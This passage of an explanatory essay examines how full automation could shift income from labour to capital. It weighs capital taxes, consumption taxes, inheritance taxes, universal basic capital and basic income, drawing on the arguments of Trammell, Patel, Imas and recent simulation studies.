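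Imas expects competition for status to help workers, since part of the appeal of a handmade suit is that few people can have one. Trammell replies that rich people can also compete for status by owning a football club, a rocket company or a larger fortune. Those who compete by investing would come to own a growing share of the world's wealth, so their tastes would increasingly determine where the money goes.

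Some people may also never have enough of what machines make. A philanthropist who wanted to create as many happy artificial minds as possible would value the billionth machine as much as the first, and so might someone buying extra years of life. Such people have more reason to save than people who are content, and Trammell shows that one of them could eventually push capital's share to 100 percent. Patel observed that Mark Zuckerberg already prefers that Meta spend its profits on data centres rather than pay him dividends he could spend on personal services. Imas answered that tycoons have usually spent their fortunes in the end, but he had no reply to the point that a few exceptions might be enough.

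Time may limit demand for human services more than money does. In another of Trammell's formulas, wellbeing is (1 − L) × N × (1 − e^(−K)) + L, where L is the fraction of their time that people spend on human-provided experiences and N measures how good machine-made experiences are. Once N × (1 − e^(−K)) is greater than 1, nobody wants any human-provided experiences, even free ones. Similarly, a rich passenger who prefers driverless cars would turn down a free ride with a human driver. This effect could lower wages as well as labour's share of income. The argument is weaker for care, because washing a patient takes up the patient's time whether a nurse or a robot does it.

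Trammell's last argument is that people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and tents they could use and spend the rest of their money on singers. People are vastly richer now and still spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors kept coming up with things like cars and smartphones. Machines that can do research could invent even faster. A scarce product also tends to attract substitutes. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of American soft-drink sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today, although its maker controls the supply.

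The economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer American households spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. Yet labour's share of income has fallen in recent decades, because firms found new uses for capital faster than rising incomes shifted spending toward those goods. Imas and Trammell both cite this result. Imas concludes that labour's share can shrink and still be substantial, and he thinks singers are the wrong comparison because care, teaching and hospitality are much larger industries. He adds that today's billionaires can buy any mass-produced good and still choose handmade clothes and art. Trammell replied in a comment on the essay that billionaires can't yet choose the goods that future machines will invent.

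Hubmer's finding supports Trammell's view that labour's share would fall, and Imas doesn't dispute that. How far it would fall is much less certain, because care and teaching grew at a time when no machine could do them. Chess is one of the few activities machines have long done better than people, and Trammell concedes that people still pay more to watch humans play. But a market like that could support a few stars without employing millions of workers.

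Wages from human-intrinsic goods also depend on how many people can afford them. If the richest 1 percent did nearly all the buying, each of them would have to hire 50 people full-time to keep half the population employed. So this work is much more likely to provide a living for most people if ownership of capital, or the income from it, is already widely spread.

### When wages rise and when they fall

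Labour's share of income can collapse while wages rise. Trammell compares workers in an automated economy to Italians, who earn a small part of the world's income but more than they would if they were the only people on Earth, because they can trade. People could gain from trading with machines in the same way, as long as machines aren't better at everything by the same proportion. If a machine is a thousand times better than a person at research but only twice as good at gardening, its owner gains by leaving the gardening to people.

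The cost of machines limits these wages. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. As computing power grows, wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker, while labour's share of income falls to zero. People might keep some jobs permanently. Fortune (2026) reports Restrepo's view that much of today's work isn't essential to growth, so it may never be automated, and computers may be used for more important problems instead.

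Suppose the computing equipment for a machine worker costs $15,000, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimated, and each dollar of capital produces $2.75 a year, as in the AK economy that doubles annually. The equipment could earn $41,250 a year in other uses, so an employer would pay a person up to that much for the same work. If the equipment cost $1,000, the limit would be $2,750. Wages rise when machines could earn more elsewhere and fall when machines get cheaper. If the wage stayed at $41,250 while output doubled every year, labour's share of income would halve every year.

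Some evidence suggests that people are finding better uses for computing. Patel points out that renting Nvidia's H100 chip costs more than it did three years ago, even though newer chips are far better. But a shortage of data centres could also raise the rental price for a few years, so the increase is little guide to wages after a decade of rapid building.

Wages could also buy less of what workers need most. If the owners of machines outbid people for land and energy, food and housing could become expensive even as gadgets became nearly free. Employers might also not want human workers at any wage. Patel and Trammell both expect machines working thousands of times faster than people to end up organising production around themselves, so that one slow or unreliable human step could spoil the result. The only jobs left would then be those where customers wanted a human.

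### Why taxing capital would cost more growth than it does now

Taxes on capital discourage saving, which matters more when growth comes from capital alone. Suppose a tax reduces the share of output that people invest by a quarter. In an ordinary economy with α at 0.4, where technology sets the long-run growth rate, output ends up about 17 percent lower than without the tax and then grows as fast as before. In the AK economy, the same tax reduces investment from 40 to 30 percent of output, and growth falls from 100 to 72.5 percent a year for as long as the tax lasts. After ten years, that economy is 233 times its original size instead of 1,024 times.

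In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel accept this drawback because they see hardly any other way to limit inequality under full automation. The size of the drawback also depends on how the government uses the revenue. If it gives the money to people who spend it, investment falls. If it buys shares or builds machines, investment needn't fall, and the public ends up owning more of the capital.

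### How quickly capital could leave

Owners can't easily move a factory to avoid a tax, but they can build the next one abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and, after the first raises its taxes, reinvests all earnings from both in the second. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the second country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years. At 100 percent a year, this takes seven months.

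Trammell and Patel give further reasons to expect capital to move more easily. Equipment such as AI chips loses about 30 percent of its value a year, so owners must replace it sooner and can put the replacement anywhere. Factories that don't need workers can go to places where few people live, and perhaps to international waters or space. Punishing tax havens would also be harder. In 2010 the United States made Switzerland abandon its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America. But a haven that attracted enough self-copying factories could soon outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

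The seven-month figure is probably too short, because it assumes the second country can absorb unlimited new investment at once. Factories need permits and electricity, and both can take a long time to get. Even so, a government that wanted to tax capital heavily would have only a few years to reach an agreement with other countries.

### Taxing what people spend

A flat tax on consumption avoids much of this problem. Suppose someone has $100 that can earn 100 percent a year. Without taxes, they can spend $100 now or $200 next year. If the government takes half of whatever they spend, they can buy $50 worth of goods now or $100 worth next year, so waiting still doubles what they get. If the government takes half of their investment income instead, they can spend $100 now or $150 next year, and they have less reason to save.

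Trammell and Patel explain in a note added to their essay in January 2026 that, in an AK economy, a flat consumption tax paid out equally to everyone causes no inefficiency. Such payments might lead people to work less today, but that would hardly matter if machines did the work. A 10% tax on all consumer spending would give each person a tenth of average consumption. If consumption doubled every year for ten years, that payment would be about a hundred times what the average person consumes now. Rich people would also find this tax harder to escape than a tax on capital, because they care much more about where they live than about where their factories are.

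Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, also find that consumption taxes could become governments' main source of revenue once AI displaces workers. They expect this to stop working if autonomous AI systems come to use a large share of resources, since a tax on human consumption wouldn't apply to those systems. Governments would then have to tax the systems directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing resource, where taking more now leaves less to take later, so the best tax rate depends on how much people care about the future.

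A consumption tax would also do little to spread ownership. The thriftiest families would pay the least relative to their wealth and still end up owning nearly everything. For anyone worried about political power as well as living standards, Trammell and Patel recommend a tax that takes a larger share of larger fortunes.

### Ways to spread ownership

Trammell and Patel would start by taxing capital progressively, and they think large inheritances are an especially promising target. People seem to care less about what their heirs receive than about their own future spending, and about half of what they leave is money they had expected to spend if they lived longer. Taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones should therefore reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would.

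They also suggest a spending requirement, like the one American law imposes on charitable foundations. In the AK economy with a 265 percent return, requiring everyone to consume at least 62 percent of their income would stop anyone's wealth from growing faster than the economy. This would have the same effect as a 100 percent tax on saving above 38 percent of income, but it might win political support more easily. The poorest might instead need a limit on spending, so that they didn't use up the capital that they and their descendants would have to live on.

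Land and minerals can't leave the country, and taxing them doesn't reduce the supply. But natural resources earn only about 5 percent of income, and a tax that took more than that would make them worthless to own. Imas agrees that a land tax would raise too little. The revenue would certainly be too little to equalise incomes, but after ten annual doublings, 5 percent of output split equally would still give everyone 51 times today's average income.

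The public could also own capital directly through universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in companies instead of a cash payment. Imas told Patel that a basic income worries him because people who can't earn a living would depend on whoever is in power, whereas shareholders have a property right. Choosing what to own is difficult because today's leading AI companies might fail and an unknown robotics firm might replace them. Trammell proposes using a broad tax to buy shares in many companies, rather than seizing shares in the few that voters have heard of.

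### Which policies would still work in the long run

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare these proposals in three main scenarios. If AI remains a tool for people to use, human work stays scarce, workers keep a stable share of income, and inequality rises for a while before returning towards its earlier level. If AI can fully automate some essential tasks but not others, the outcome is similar, though output rises more during the transition and the period of higher inequality may last longer. If AI can do every essential task, chips and robots become the bottleneck, and their owners' share of income approaches 100 percent while the shares of workers and AI software approach zero.

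Each policy has much the same long-run effects in all three scenarios. The table assumes that the government pays out the revenue from every tax equally.

| Policy | Effect on gaps in ownership | Effect on gaps in income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Narrows them | Narrows them |
| Tax on capital or computing equipment | None | Narrows them |
| Sale of permits to build chips and robots | None | Narrows them |
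| Tax on energy or land | None | Narrows them, less reliably |
| Tax on consumption | None | Narrows them, less reliably |
| Tax on the use of AI software | None | None |

A tax on AI software fails because the software's share of income is shrinking, although Growiec and colleagues think it could work well in the first years. Permits resemble a capital tax but are harder to evade, since companies have to buy them before they build. Universal basic capital is the only policy that changes who owns what, and it works only if people can't sell their stakes.

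Stakes in companies also grow with the economy automatically, whereas a cash payment grows only if the law provides for it. A payment equal to half of average income today would be worth 0.05 percent of average income after ten annual doublings if it stayed fixed. Owners of capital would have good reason to lobby for slow increases. The comparison gives only the direction of each effect. It largely leaves out how much taxes would reduce saving or drive capital abroad, and these effects matter most when growth is explosive.

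### A simulated economy with taxes

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) tests how taxes and a basic income affect wealth inequality by simulating 2,000 households for 600 periods while machines take over most tasks. Some households persistently earn higher returns than others, which is enough to concentrate wealth. Without taxes, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at 0.63. A 30 percent income tax that pays for a basic income lowers it only to 0.58, while a wealth tax lowers it to 0.19 at a rate of 1 percent and 0.15 at 2 percent. Higher wealth tax rates reduce it no further. When the government promises everyone an income but levies only a 15 percent income tax, its debt grows endlessly.

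The wealth tax works so well partly because the simulated government takes shares at their recorded value, without lowering their price or having trouble collecting them. Wossnig therefore calls the result an upper bound. Wealthy households do move about 2 percent of their wealth abroad for each percentage point of tax, but this figure comes from studies of economies with ordinary returns.

The simulated economy also grows by a large multiple and then levels off, so its tax rates don't apply to a boom. In the earlier example of annual doubling, the family that reinvested half its income multiplied its wealth by 2.325 a year while the economy doubled. A government would have to take 14 percent of that family's wealth every year to stop its share from rising.

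Wossnig's results are more striking for countries that import AI. Wossnig assumes that a foreign company charges well above cost for AI and takes the extra profit, about 13 percent of the country's output, out of the country each year as a licence fee. The company uses the money to buy up the country's capital.

| Policy | Revenue (percent of output) | Share of the country's capital that foreigners own |
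|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0 | 69 percent |
| 15 percent tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64 percent |
| 10 percent levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51 percent |
| 30 percent tax on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40 percent |

A robot tax is easy to collect but misses most of the profit. A wealth tax on residents also misses it because the AI company's owners live abroad, though it would work in the owners' own country. The 13 percent figure is an assumption, since the leading AI companies still lose money and competition might keep prices low. If AI companies' profits grew with automation, the figure could instead reach a quarter of output.

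### What it would cost to give everyone today's average income

World output is about $12,000 a year per person. The table shows what share of output a government would have to collect to pay everyone that amount, assuming population doesn't change.

| Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 86 percent | 74 percent | 64 percent |
| 15 percent | 50 percent | 25 percent | 12 percent |
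| 30 percent | 27 percent | 7 percent | 2 percent |
| 100 percent | 3 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.003 percent |

After ten annual doublings, a tax of about 0.1 percent of output would be enough to fund a basic income. Paying everyone in the world the current American average of nearly $90,000 would take about 0.7 percent. In the AK economy, the 0.1 percent tax would take about 0.27 percent of owners' capital a year and lower their return from 265 to 264.7 percent. Hardly anyone would move a factory abroad to avoid that. Competition between countries could therefore defeat attempts to equalise wealth and still allow a basic income.

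If carers' pay had kept up with output, $12,000 would buy only 23 minutes of a carer's time, but many people would then be earning high wages as carers and wouldn't need the payment. If human work had instead become nearly worthless, care would be cheap.

The first years would be harder, because the economy would still be too small to keep the tax low. In the interview, Patel raised the possibility that AI might put many people out of work before it created enough wealth to support them. Trammell thinks this could happen only in a narrow range of cases, since machines good enough to replace so many people would also make the economy grow quickly and small savings go a long way. Imas worries more about a slow decline. American telephone operators lost their jobs to automation over about twenty years, and many ended up in worse-paid work. Governments react quickly when unemployment jumps by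 two or three points, as they did during the Covid pandemic, but they may never treat a gradual slide into worse jobs as an emergency.

Owners of capital might be able to afford redistribution without anyone being able to make them pay. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to get easier for as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need high rewards to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. But no country has yet adopted a permanent universal basic income, and a government whose revenue and army no longer depended on workers could cancel one with less risk to itself than governments face when they cancel benefits now. Giving people shares instead would reduce this danger but not remove it, because shares also depend on courts to enforce owners' rights. Elected governments could set up either system today,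 while most of their voters still earn wages.

People in countries that own little of the AI industry can't vote for such a tax in the countries where the capital is located. Trammell suggests that these countries buy a stake in the world economy early, through national funds or by subsidising their citizens' own investments. If a fund initially invested $234 per citizen, doubled every year for ten years and then began paying out 5 percent of its value annually, each citizen would receive $12,000 a year. If the fund grew by 30 percent a year instead, the payout would be about $160 a year. In both cases, the citizens would rely on foreign governments to keep respecting the fund's ownership of its shares.
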